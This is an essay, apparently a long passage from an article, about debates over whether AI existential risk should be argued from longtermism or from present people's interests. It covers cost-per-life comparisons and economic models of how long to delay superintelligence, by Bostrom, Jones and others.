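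Someone who taught introductory groups converted the risk into expected deaths per year. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next century is about one in 1,000 each year, or 7 million expected deaths annually, roughly 17 times as many as malaria causes. A 1% chance is 700,000 deaths a year, which the teacher considered as important as malaria and much more neglected. A 0.1% chance is 70,000. The comparison shows listeners why a 1% chance matters, but it also gives those who think the risk is much lower a reason to put malaria first.

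Another commenter thought longtermism gave a more robust argument. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years were only one in 1,000, a longtermist would consider it an extremely important problem, and possibly the most important one. The argument that "you and everyone you know will die" works only if the chance is high, around 1% or more. The commenter thought the public arguments for such a high chance were fragile, and that someone could fairly easily invent equally good ones for a low chance. The commenter's own estimate came mostly from years of working on the subject, and they could not explain it in a few paragraphs.

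A commenter who described himself as a psychology professor agreed with Alexander that existential risk gets more attention and feels more urgent. But he warned that people who already understood the risk could become burnt out, pessimistic, fatalistic or paralysed. He thought hopeful visions of the long-term future could help them keep going, and that some of the public might also respond better to hope than to alarm. He called this a hunch and said somebody should test it.

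Another reply concerned people who think so badly of human society that they see little worth saving. A warning about extinction will hardly move them. They may first have to believe that the future could be much better and that a competent group of people is trying to make it so.

Fear may be better for getting people's attention, and hope for keeping them at work. If so, both sides could be right about the listeners they had in mind. Nanda and Alexander were mostly discussing what to say first, and neither wanted to stop people from arguing about the far future later.

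### A disagreement about facts

The journalist Matthew Yglesias brought the argument to a wider audience in August 2022, when MacAskill's book was getting a lot of publicity. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, an article for his newsletter Slow Boring, he wrote that there was "nothing philosophically controversial" about trying to prevent human extinction if it was likely to happen soon. The controversial part, he argued, was the factual claim that AI might cause it within 20 to 40 years.

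Yglesias thought the movement's history had made this hard to see. Early effective altruists had challenged people's values. Nobody disputed that Burundi was poorer than Baltimore, but many donors still preferred to support an aquarium in Baltimore. With AI, most people already thought extinction would be terrible, but they disagreed about whether it was likely.

He imagined a bed-net researcher who discovers a new malaria parasite that will very probably wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. She would need to convince others that the parasite was real, but they wouldn't have to share the moral outlook that had led her to study malaria.

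Yglesias contrasted this with a choice that does depend on longtermism. Suppose climate change has a 0.001% chance of causing human extinction, and killing half of all people now would reduce it to 0.0001%. He said that the killing would be right under a certain kind of longtermist logic, which most people would find odd. Whether it saves more lives than it takes depends on how many people the future could hold. The reduction is nine in a million, so with 100 trillion future people it saves about 900 million expected lives, far fewer than the 4 billion people killed. With the 10<sup>24</sup> people that Greaves and MacAskill considered a reasonable minimum, it saves vastly more than 4 billion. Yglesias's point was that people worried about AI weren't arguing this way. Cotra had by then brought her median date for transformative AI forward to 2040, and she thought that without specific countermeasures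 the companies' research would probably lead to an AI takeover.

His argument works best if the danger is as likely as Cotra believed. Almost anyone would want to stop a parasite that would very probably kill everyone. If the chance were 1%, most people would still want somebody to work on it, but they might disagree about how much to spend and what to give up. Nanda's lower bounds are in this range, where moral views begin to matter again.

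When the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that putting existential risk first does require counting future people, Yglesias answered that the idea of prioritising was "a little bit fake". He already did nearly everything he could about AI, which for a journalist meant writing about it occasionally, and more columns would only have bored his readers. His newsletter also gave 10% of its subscription revenue to a GiveWell fund, and the two activities did not conflict. His answer may hold for many people with jobs outside the field, but it is less help to a student choosing a career or a foundation dividing its budget.

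Yglesias also wrote that the longtermists working on AI didn't seem to be motivated by any unusual ideas about the long term. Many of them would have disagreed. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who shared most of MacAskill's outlook, wrote in a review of his book *What We Owe The Future* that many people had made it their life's passion to stop new technologies killing everyone in the next 100 years. They expected the danger soon, as Yglesias said, but they often worked on it out of deep concern for the trillions of people who might live later.

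Bayesian Investor's blog post *What We Owe the Future* (2022) quotes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for warning that AI will probably kill everyone, that for any sane person who cares about life, what is really at stake is "the future galaxies". Yudkowsky thought other people failed to respond even to a danger that would soon kill them all, because they had despaired of life or their attention wandered. According to the same blogger, he had also been fairly explicit that nobody needs longtermism to be persuaded to focus on AI. These two views could both be true if the people most willing to act on the near danger also tend to be those who care about the far future.

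On 23 August, Alexander (2022) repeated much of his April post in *Book Review*, including the claim that longtermism rarely gives different answers from "near-termism". He also explained why he didn't want his concern about extinction to depend on longtermism. MacAskill's book defends the idea that creating happy people is good, which leads step by step to the repugnant conclusion. Alexander preferred to reject the first step, even if that meant saying that creating a happy person is not praiseworthy. He said he would also give up his own principles and look for others if a philosopher showed that they led to a terrible conclusion.

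Alexander hoped humanity would have a long and glorious future, but he was content to work against existential risks because he didn't want them to kill him and everyone he knew. He reasoned that MacAskill must believe longtermism gives a different answer to some important questions, or he wouldn't have written a book to promote it, but after reading the book Alexander still wasn't sure what those questions were.

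## MacAskill's reply, and whether people alive now should want AI delayed

William MacAskill replied to Alexander's post, *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, in a long comment. It mentions early reviews of *What We Owe the Future* and a recent profile in The New Yorker, so he must have written it around August 2022, about four months after the post. He wanted people to promote both existential risk and longtermism and see which appealed to whom. He preferred longtermism himself. Early message tests gave him no clear reason to choose existential risk instead, but his main reason for preferring longtermism had little to do with how well either message persuaded people.

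MacAskill had the mild kind of longtermism in mind. He was more confident in it than in strong longtermism, and he thought it achieved almost as much because, for now, the two views usually lead to the same actions.

### Goals and means

MacAskill was nervous about any plan to promote something other than what its backers fundamentally care about, though he was more open to promoting a weaker version of it. He argued that people should promote goals rather than means, because the best means can change. A war might break out, or researchers might learn that advanced AI is much further off than they had thought. People who had accepted only the means would then have no reason to look for another way to reach the goal.

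He gave two examples. If campaigners who care about animals tell people to eat less meat for their health, some listeners may switch from beef to chicken. That fits the health argument, but a chicken yields far less meat than a cow, so more animals die. The second was the 1970s campaign against nuclear power, which left environmentalists hating what he considered one of the best clean technologies available.

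MacAskill also advised people to promote the ideas they were least likely to give up in the next ten years. For him that was mild longtermism, but he accepted that others might be more confident that transformative AI is a very big deal and that too few people are thinking about it.

By this test, Nanda had done nothing wrong. He wasn't a longtermist, and he wanted to stop AI from killing people now alive for their own sake. MacAskill's rule is mainly a warning to longtermists who talk about the danger to the living because they expect that argument to be better received.

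Alexander had claimed the two views rarely differ in practice. MacAskill doubted this, and thought any agreement could easily break down as more money went into existential risk or as the evidence changed. He still believed a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

He described three ways in which the message "holy shit, x-risk" could go wrong:

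1. Recruits might overlook threats to the long future that kill nobody, such as an AI that works as intended but locks in bad values.
2. People who aren't longtermists might learn how much AI could do for them, perhaps even a blissful digital immortality. If they thought the risk was small by comparison, they would want to speed AI up, which he called a common view in Silicon Valley.
3. AI progress might slow down over the next ten years, so that the near danger no longer looked so high. Recruits might then drift away instead of taking up the next-best longtermist work, and the people who had raised the alarm would get a bad reputation.

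AI progress has sped up since 2022, so the third has not happened. The second is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. A person could believe everything Nanda said about the danger, care about everyone alive, and still want the technology sooner.

Nanda found the comment reasonable overall and was much happier to see people promote mild longtermism than the strong kind. But he pointed out that nobody will work on AI risk without first accepting the arguments that AI is dangerous, and he wasn't convinced that hearing about longtermism makes those arguments easier to accept. He also worried about people who agree about the danger but stay away because they think they must also care about 10<sup>30</sup> future people.

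He conceded that it was harder to persuade people about AI risk than about longtermism, though he suspected that more effort had gone into refining the longtermist message. He also doubted that spreading longtermist values would matter much if advanced AI was less than 20 years away, and asked whether MacAskill expected those values to influence what people built into it. He was mostly discussing how to get people into AI safety careers, and didn't address the possibility that some of them might want advanced AI sooner.

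### The price of delay in "Astronomical Waste"

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, had compared speed with safety almost twenty years earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper began with the resources humanity loses by not yet having settled space. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives with every second of delay.

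Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though delay has this cost. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically cause delays of only years or decades. He calculated that for a utilitarian who counts all possible future people, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years, 10 million years is 1% of it. In Bostrom's paper, "astronomical waste" meant the cost of delay, but longtermists often use it to mean what extinction would destroy, as the EA Forum's article *Astronomical waste* points out.

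Even at this exchange rate, a longtermist shouldn't wait forever. A commenter under Alexander's post thought a longtermist would wait a century to cut an AI's chance of killing everyone from one in a trillion to one in a quadrillion, while someone focused on the present would switch it on. But with a billion years at stake, removing a one-in-a-trillion risk justifies a delay of only about nine hours. A century's wait becomes worthwhile once it lowers the risk by about one in ten million, which is still a tiny amount.

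Bostrom reached a different answer for utilitarians with a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a harm he put in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but wouldn't override everything else. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a breakthrough such as a treatment for ageing below 1%, and some people now alive might benefit enormously if they live long enough to see one. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the risk that these people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe, while someone who counts all possible people should always choose safety.

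### Forty years or a thousand

Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If AI goes well, it cures diseases and treats ageing, and they live for another 1,000 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Someone who must either build it today or never build it, and who wants to maximise the expected years of life of people now alive, should build it if

(1 − *p*) × 1,000 > 40,

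where *p* is the chance of disaster. That holds for any risk below 96%. Even a 90% chance of killing everyone passes, because a tenth of 1,000 years is 100 years.

But people could also build AI later, after more work on safety. The table uses an assumed risk of 20% today and an assumed death rate of one person in 40 each year until AI arrives. That death rate gives the same average of 40 remaining years of life.

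| Choice | Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected years of life per person |
|---|---|---|
| Never build it | none | 40 |
| Build it now | 20% | 800 |
| Wait one year | 19% | 791 |
| Wait one year | 15% | 830 |
| Wait ten years | none | 788 |

About 2.5% of people die during a one-year delay to AI, so for people alive now the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points. A ten-year delay is too long for them even if it removes the risk completely. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, a longtermist would accept a ten-year delay to lower the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

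The table overstates how many people would die during a delay, however, because most deaths come near the end of life. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. Over ten years that is about 8% of people now alive, compared with 22% in the table. With the lower figure, the expected total is about 930 years if people wait ten years to remove a 20% risk, and 800 if they build AI now. A one-year wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about half a percentage point. A present-focused view can therefore support a delay of several years, but only if people use the time to make AI much safer.

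### Jones's model of growth and extinction

AI might also make people much richer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for that. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) supposes that each year people use AI, it raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that people decide at the outset how long to use it. The growth rate is deliberately generous, and Jones made up the risk for illustration. The paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

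A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, based on the value of a statistical life. That is about six years' consumption for the average person, who consumes about $40,000 a year. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% and reduces expected life by 1%, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, well-being has a ceiling however rich people become, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of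 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start in either case, because a year of life is already worth more than the growth AI would bring.

Jones also considered a single gamble, in which people adopt AI permanently and face all the risk at once. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The column for infinite consumption represents a "singularity", in which growth accelerates without limit.

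| Risk aversion | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

People with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 would accept only a small risk of death from AI, even in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones (2025) later explained in his slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people who already live well need more years to enjoy their lives. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the same people would accept a risk of more than one in four. Extra years don't lose their value as extra televisions do, and someone weighing death from cancer against death from AI cares only about the total risk.

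Jones's model is not strictly present-focused, because it also counts later generations at a discount. When he reduced the discount and assumed that AI only made people richer, the acceptable risk fell towards zero, as a longtermist would expect. When he assumed that AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But in this model people either take the gamble now or never take it. A longtermist who was free to wait could have both the longer lives and the lower risk.

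Jones listed the option of waiting while safety improves among the things he had left out. He also treated a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he noted that many people feel the two are different. Parfit's comparison of the two wars depends on that difference.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added two of the missing factors. When he assumed that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, the best length of time to use AI fell from 37 years to 15 in one case, because people had less to gain from the gamble. He then tested a six-month pause that lowered the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI raising growth to 30%. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good, but in the best case it raised the value of the future by more than 3%. He also tried to calculate the ideal length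 of pause, but in 2025 he reported an error in that calculation. With the corrected code, he found that pausing was better in some cases he had previously missed.

The interests of people alive now can also justify heavy spending on AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. Funding safety research, unlike delaying AI, doesn't require anyone to wait longer for a cure.

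### Bostrom's 2026 paper

In early 2026, Bostrom returned to the question of speed and safety in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He examined when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He called his approach person-affecting, but it is a present-focused view, since it counts only people now alive. He was partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book that if anyone builds such an AI, everyone dies. Bostrom replied that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compared building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal.

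His simplest calculation is the one above, with 1,400 years in place of 1,000. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and a person who always faced that risk would live about 1,400 more years on average. With that figure, building superintelligence at once is better than never building it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

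Bostrom then let people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The wait that gives them the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

Here *p* is the risk if they launch today, *r* is the rate at which research shrinks it, and *m*<sub>0</sub> (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> (1/1,400) are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch immediately. When research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they should do so at any starting risk below about 19%.

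The table gives Bostrom's results for that rate of progress. Each row after the first keeps the assumptions of the row above it and adds another.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year ahead | no wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
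| Life after AI is twice as good | no wait | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a longer life | no wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The wait is shorter if research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and usually also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom used the same steady death rate of one in 40 as in the earlier example, which overstates how many people would die during the first few years. A more realistic rate would make short waits more attractive.

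The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With the 3% discount in the table, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of about 44% if the only choice is to launch now or never. Many people would discount their thirteenth century of life at a higher rate.

Bostrom expected safety research to go fastest just after the dangerous system is built, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. So in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, where researchers can test the system but don't know how dangerous it is, the best plan is to launch soon if it keeps passing the tests and to wait if it keeps failing.

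The best date also differs from person to person, because a dying 80-year-old has less time to wait for a safer system than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom concluded that old, sick and poor people should generally want AI sooner, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. He considered the opposing view that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little, which would favour the young and a much longer wait. He suspected that people find this view plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might prevent.

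He warned that attempts to pause AI development could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or a brief pause might become a permanent ban. He said his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy, and he left the effects on future generations for later work.

### Objections to leaving out the future

Readers objected to the choice of values more than to the mathematics. In the comments under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that besides living long and well, people want their children to be happy and the world to carry on. Bostrom replied that he had discussed concern for relatives. He thought its effects might roughly cancel out, since old people may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.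 He agreed that he had set aside the wish for the world not to end.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, LessWrong, objected more strongly. He said Bostrom's conclusion was bound to follow from the assumptions that only living people matter and that only AI can make them nearly immortal. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This goes a little too far, because in Bostrom's simplest model the gamble needs about a 3% chance of success, and no elixir of life ever had that. But a generation that wrongly believed an elixir had a 5% chance of working would have taken the gamble.

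Habryka also argued that governments care about people who don't exist yet, since they plan for climate change and store nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens and often leave debts to later ones. Both can be right if governments care about future people, but much less than about present ones. Bostrom's calculation gives future people no weight at all, though, and if there could be 100 trillion of them, even a tiny weight could reverse the result.

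Bostrom said he wasn't claiming that his assumptions were correct. He thought they could be part of a more complex moral view, or deserve some weight when a person is torn between several views. Habryka replied that the paper often omits this qualification, for instance where it calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding "if only living people count".

Another commenter, cousin_it, thought Bostrom had left out fates worse than death, such as a few powerful people controlling AI and keeping everyone else in permanent servitude. If there were a 10% chance that everyone would spend 1,400 years in a state as bad as the good outcome is good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97% to about 77%. Others doubted that the powerful would want servants once machines did everything better, though cousin_it thought they might still enjoy dominating people.

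Some asked why defeating ageing had to depend on AI. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer delay better for people alive now. He thought they should prefer a much slower and more cautious approach to AI if they were safe from both ageing and other catastrophes.

### People who accept the danger and build anyway

Nanda thought a 1% chance that AI kills everyone was enough to justify working on AI safety. In every row of Bostrom's table, the best delay at a starting risk that low is zero. At that risk, someone who accepts Nanda's claim, counts only people alive now and expects AI to cure ageing has good reason to fund safety research but little reason to slow AI down. At Nanda's own estimate of 10–20%, the best delay in the model is a few years at most. A much higher estimate can justify ten years or more, so people who count only those alive now may disagree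 about a pause because they disagree about the risk.

MacAskill's worry is therefore well founded for people who think the danger is real but small. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had already found that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even higher risks. He added that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If better techniques cut the danger from 60% to 30%, for example, a developer who would otherwise have held back might go ahead.

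Kulveit had predicted that people would use Bostrom's paper informally to argue for speed, whatever its caveats. On 16 February 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) under a heading that said superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". He was describing Bostrom's argument rather than making his own, and he also mentioned the case for slowing down near the end.

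The mathematician Olle Häggström feared that the paper would encourage Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström noted that Amodei had written at length about how AI could go terribly wrong while insisting that developers must press on. He thought that glory and ambition probably motivated Amodei more than money did. Häggström describes someone who takes the danger seriously and builds the technology anyway, but one critic's reading of one man doesn't show that hearing about existential risk without longtermism makes people want to build AI.

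Häggström also doubted that most people would accept the gamble for themselves. He expected them to refuse a chance of living to 1,000 if it came with a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He thought that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he criticised Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A patient can refuse a risky operation, but a company that launches a dangerous AI imposes the risk on everyone else too.

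## August 2022: does existential risk still come first if only present people count?

Eli Lifland was sceptical of several posts that recommended introducing existential risk without appealing to future people. Most of them argued or implied that reducing the risk would still be a top priority if only present people counted. In August 2022 he tested this by giving future people no weight and comparing the cost of saving one present life through existential risk work and through global health work. For global health work, such as malaria nets, he used GiveWell's figure of $4,500 per life.

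| Work | Risk this century | Deaths if it happens | Cost of cutting the risk by a hundredth | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10% | 8 billion | $3 billion | $375 |
| Animal welfare | – | – | – | $450 (equivalent) |
| Preventing engineered disease | 3% | 8 billion | about $2.4 billion | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | 40% | 5 billion | $25 billion | $1,250 |
| Malaria nets | – | – | – | $4,500 |

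### Where the figures came from

80,000 Hours had estimated several years earlier that another $100 million a year would lower the risk from AI by 1%. Lifland guessed that the spending would have to continue for 30 years, and took the 10% chance of an AI catastrophe from Ord. The sum is

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375.

It wasn't clear whether 80,000 Hours meant a hundredth of the risk or a whole percentage point. Lifland chose the more cautious reading. Under the other reading, the cost would be less than $40.

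He was less cautious about engineered disease. A paper on biosecurity had estimated that $250 billion would cut the risk by a hundredth, and Ord put the risk at 3%, which gives

$250 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.03) = about $104,000.

That is 23 times the cost of saving a life with nets. But the paper called its estimate conservative, so Lifland supposed the work might be 10 to 100 times as effective and used the optimistic end of that range, which gives $1,000 per life. He reasoned that the same work would also prevent deaths in smaller, much more likely pandemics. A commenter gave the example of vaccine research, which prepares for the worst diseases and also helped against COVID-19. Vaccines had saved an estimated 20 million lives in that pandemic.

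80,000 Hours put the probability of nuclear war over the next hundred years at between 10% and 85%, and Lifland used 40%. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez had estimated that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people on average. Lifland knew of no estimate of how far money could reduce the danger, so he adapted one from biosecurity, assuming that $25 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. That is a tenth of the paper's figure and about ten times the figure behind his $1,000 estimate for disease. Had he used the same figure for both, preventing nuclear war would have come out about eight times cheaper per life saved than preventing engineered disease. The nuclear estimate may also be too favourable because the 40% seems to include smaller wars that would kill far fewer than 5 billion people.

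The animal figure came from a forum post that found animal welfare work about ten times as effective as GiveWell's charities. The figure depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts. One commenter said the post had weighted animals by neuron count, which is close to the most pessimistic plausible method. Another, who gave a chicken twice the weight of a human, had found campaigns for hens 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's fund. A donor who counts only those alive today would object to all these figures, because farmed chickens live 40 days to two years, and a campaign for better cages mostly helps birds that haven't hatched yet.

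Lifland also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 for existential risk work in general. Linch, a forum user, had proposed a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. A commenter objected that Linch had named a price worth paying, which doesn't show that anyone can do the work for that price. Linch thought the figure could still be used with a moderate penalty, which was needed because some of the projects would help civilisation recover from a catastrophe but wouldn't prevent most of the deaths.

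### Why Lifland treated a twelvefold lead as a rough tie

In the table, AI safety costs a twelfth as much per life saved as bed nets. Lifland nevertheless described the costs as approximately equal, meaning within a factor of 10 to 100. A single judgement had changed his estimate for disease by a factor of 100. An older model of AI safety had produced costs from $16 to $12,000 per life saved in the present generation, a range that includes the cost of nets.

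Lifland suspected that even 80,000 Hours was too hopeful about how much AI risk could be reduced. He discounted the much higher estimates he had seen from people in the field, because believing the work is effective helps people stay motivated, and those who doubt it are less likely to join. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, also thought that, given the projects available to fund, AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than the 80,000 Hours figure implied. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money Open Philanthropy gives away, said that being "merely 4-20X better" than the alternatives didn't seem decisive.

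A rough estimate can be too low as well as too high, so someone who trusted these numbers and wanted to save the most lives should still have given to AI safety. Lifland claimed only that the case wasn't clear. He argued that if future people don't count, a strong preference for work on existential risk depends on claims about how easily money reduces that risk, and on how much animals matter.

Lifland applied the same test to Alexander's second sum. Alexander had thought that $30 million could probably lower the risk by much more than one in a million. Lifland pointed out that this price equals $3 billion for 0.01 percentage points, only three times the most that Linch's fund would pay for that reduction. Such estimates could easily be wrong by that much. He also disagreed that nobody can reason about reductions as small as one in a million. A day's work by an average AI safety researcher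 must reduce the risk by much less than that, and people still have to decide whether to pay for it.

### Seven generations or one

A commenter on Nanda's post had tried a similar sum. Suppose $100 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and count seven generations of 8 billion people each. Then the cost per life is

$100 billion ÷ (7 × 8 billion × 0.001) = about $1,780.

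The commenter compared this with about $4,500 for a programme that gives children malaria medicine. Given how uncertain the first figure was, the commenter didn't think it was clearly worth changing careers for.

If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the cost is seven times higher, at $12,500, and the malaria programme is almost three times as cost-effective. The two are equally cost-effective if just under three generations count. With these inputs, putting existential risk first requires a donor to care about grandchildren who haven't been born, but not about trillions of people.

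Others in the discussion thought $100 billion was far too much. Linch's best estimate was less than $10 billion for the same reduction, or under $1,250 per living person saved. Todd's estimate of $10 billion for a whole percentage point comes to about $125 per life. But a new donation adds to whatever others will spend, and Todd guessed that a later dollar would do 10 to 100 times less good than a dollar from the first billion. If Lifland's $375 applied to the early money, saving a life with later money would cost between $3,750 and $37,500. AI safety would still narrowly beat nets at $3,750 but would lose badly at $37,500.

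Lifland wasn't sure that AI safety had many easy opportunities, since researchers hadn't agreed on the basic nature of the problem. Someone who replied to him guessed that returns were roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending reduces risk by the same amount, though they might increase for the first $100 million. If returns are logarithmic, the cost of saving one more life rises in proportion to total spending. If it were $375 when the total was $3 billion, it would be $4,500 at $36 billion. Linch thought nobody yet understood the field well enough to be confident that the last dollar would achieve so little.

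Todd concluded that people who count only the present generation should probably not donate to reducing existential risk. He thought it would be their top priority only if they valued future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. That is a large multiple, but much smaller than a longtermist would accept.

A commenter pointed out that Lifland, too, had ignored how many of today's people will die of other causes during the century. If, for simplicity, there are equal numbers of people of every age up to 80, everyone dies at 80, and a catastrophe is equally likely in any year of the century, then on average only 40% of the people alive today would still be alive when it happened. The cost of saving one of them would rise from $375 to about $940 through AI safety, and to about $3,100 through preventing nuclear war.

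The victims would also be older, losing about 27 years each instead of 40. Nets mostly save young children, who might then live another 60 years. For a donor who counts years of life, AI safety would be only about twice as good as nets, rather than twelve times. This correction matters less to people who expect the danger soon. If the danger were spread evenly over the next 20 years, almost nine in ten of today's people would live to face it, and the cost would rise only to about $430.

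### Suspicious convergence

Lifland had doubted the claim before doing any calculations because it seemed too convenient. People were supposed to work on existential risk whether they cared about all future generations equally or not at all. Effective altruists call this kind of agreement "suspicious convergence". Counting 100 trillion future people multiplies the value of preventing extinction by more than 12,000 but changes the value of a malaria net much less. It would be a coincidence if the same cause still came first after such a large change. Lewis had raised a similar suspicion in 2018.

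Linch thought the coincidence had an innocent explanation. Effective altruists had chosen their global health charities from among those with plenty of evidence, but had found existential risk after setting aside almost all their reluctance to consider strange or uncertain ideas. A wider search may well find something better, even for people alive now.

But a wider search also turns up more mistakes. When people compare many rough estimates and choose the highest, they tend to choose one that is too high, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. GiveWell's estimates come from years of dedicated work, while Linch said much of the reasoning behind the proposed fund came from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking" and a few days of adjustments. Linch had never understood any principled way to correct for this, and thought the main question was how far to mark down an estimate for lack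 of rigour. Marking AI safety down by a factor of 12 would bring it level with nets.

### Alexander's and Yglesias's replies

Alexander had trouble seeing which real decision the table could affect. Ordinary people choosing between preventing the death of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages won't decide by calculating cost per life. The movement didn't decide that way either, since it spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI combined. And a perfect philosopher would have many other questions to settle first. For example, an AI that killed everyone might also end all animal suffering and pleasure, and counting that could make extinction look ten times worse, or even good. Alexander thought there were perhaps a dozen questions like this, and that for most people longtermism was no more fundamental than the others.

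On the question about animals, one of Lifland's readers thought that because extinction would spare billions of animals from factory farms, someone who counts animals but not the future has much less reason to prevent it, at least until factory farming ends.

Alexander added that his own longtermism, "such as it is", rested on a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. This concedes much of Lifland's argument, because someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the deaths it involves already counts something besides the people now alive. The table does not include that.

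Lifland replied that he had been thinking about how to recruit people. He thought it was far from clear that someone who counted only present people would reach the same conclusions as a longtermist, so a pitch that assumed this was somewhat dishonest. He wanted recruits to have coherent reasons for giving their careers to the work. He agreed that speakers should start with the danger and bring in the word "longtermism" later, as long as they made clear that the long future was part of the reason for giving the danger such priority. He also thought that if a dozen questions could each change a ranking that ignores the future, that was a reason to mention the future, because it might outweigh them.

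Yglesias, who had called the idea of prioritising "a little bit fake", gave another reason in Slow Boring. New money for catastrophic risks had come on top of the money for global health. He had never heard anyone claim to be $75 million short of a plan that would probably prevent extinction, and he was pretty sure that anyone with such a plan could get the money. He had written more about pandemics than about AI simply because he had more specific things to recommend.

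On Twitter, Lifland accepted this reasoning for Yglesias himself but not for most people choosing a career, who can't spend the same years on two problems. Yglesias found the movement's focus on careers "a bit eccentric (most people are old)", but agreed that his logic didn't apply to that choice. Society as a whole can do more about both malaria and extinction, but the ranking matters when one person or one fund has to choose between them.

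### Rethink Priorities' first model

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a tool for comparing causes that took much more account of uncertainty. Users enter a range for each input instead of a single number, and the tool runs 150,000 simulations with values drawn from those ranges. In most simulations, a project to reduce existential risk achieves nothing. In some it causes the extinction it was supposed to prevent, and in a few it saves a civilisation that goes on to settle the galaxy.

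With a long future, reducing existential risk had by far the highest expected value. But the average kept switching between positive and negative from one run to the next, and took billions of simulations to stabilize. The result depended mainly on how long humanity's successors would survive and how quickly they would spread through space, both almost completely unknown. Animal welfare came out well ahead of global health, though with somewhat more uncertainty.

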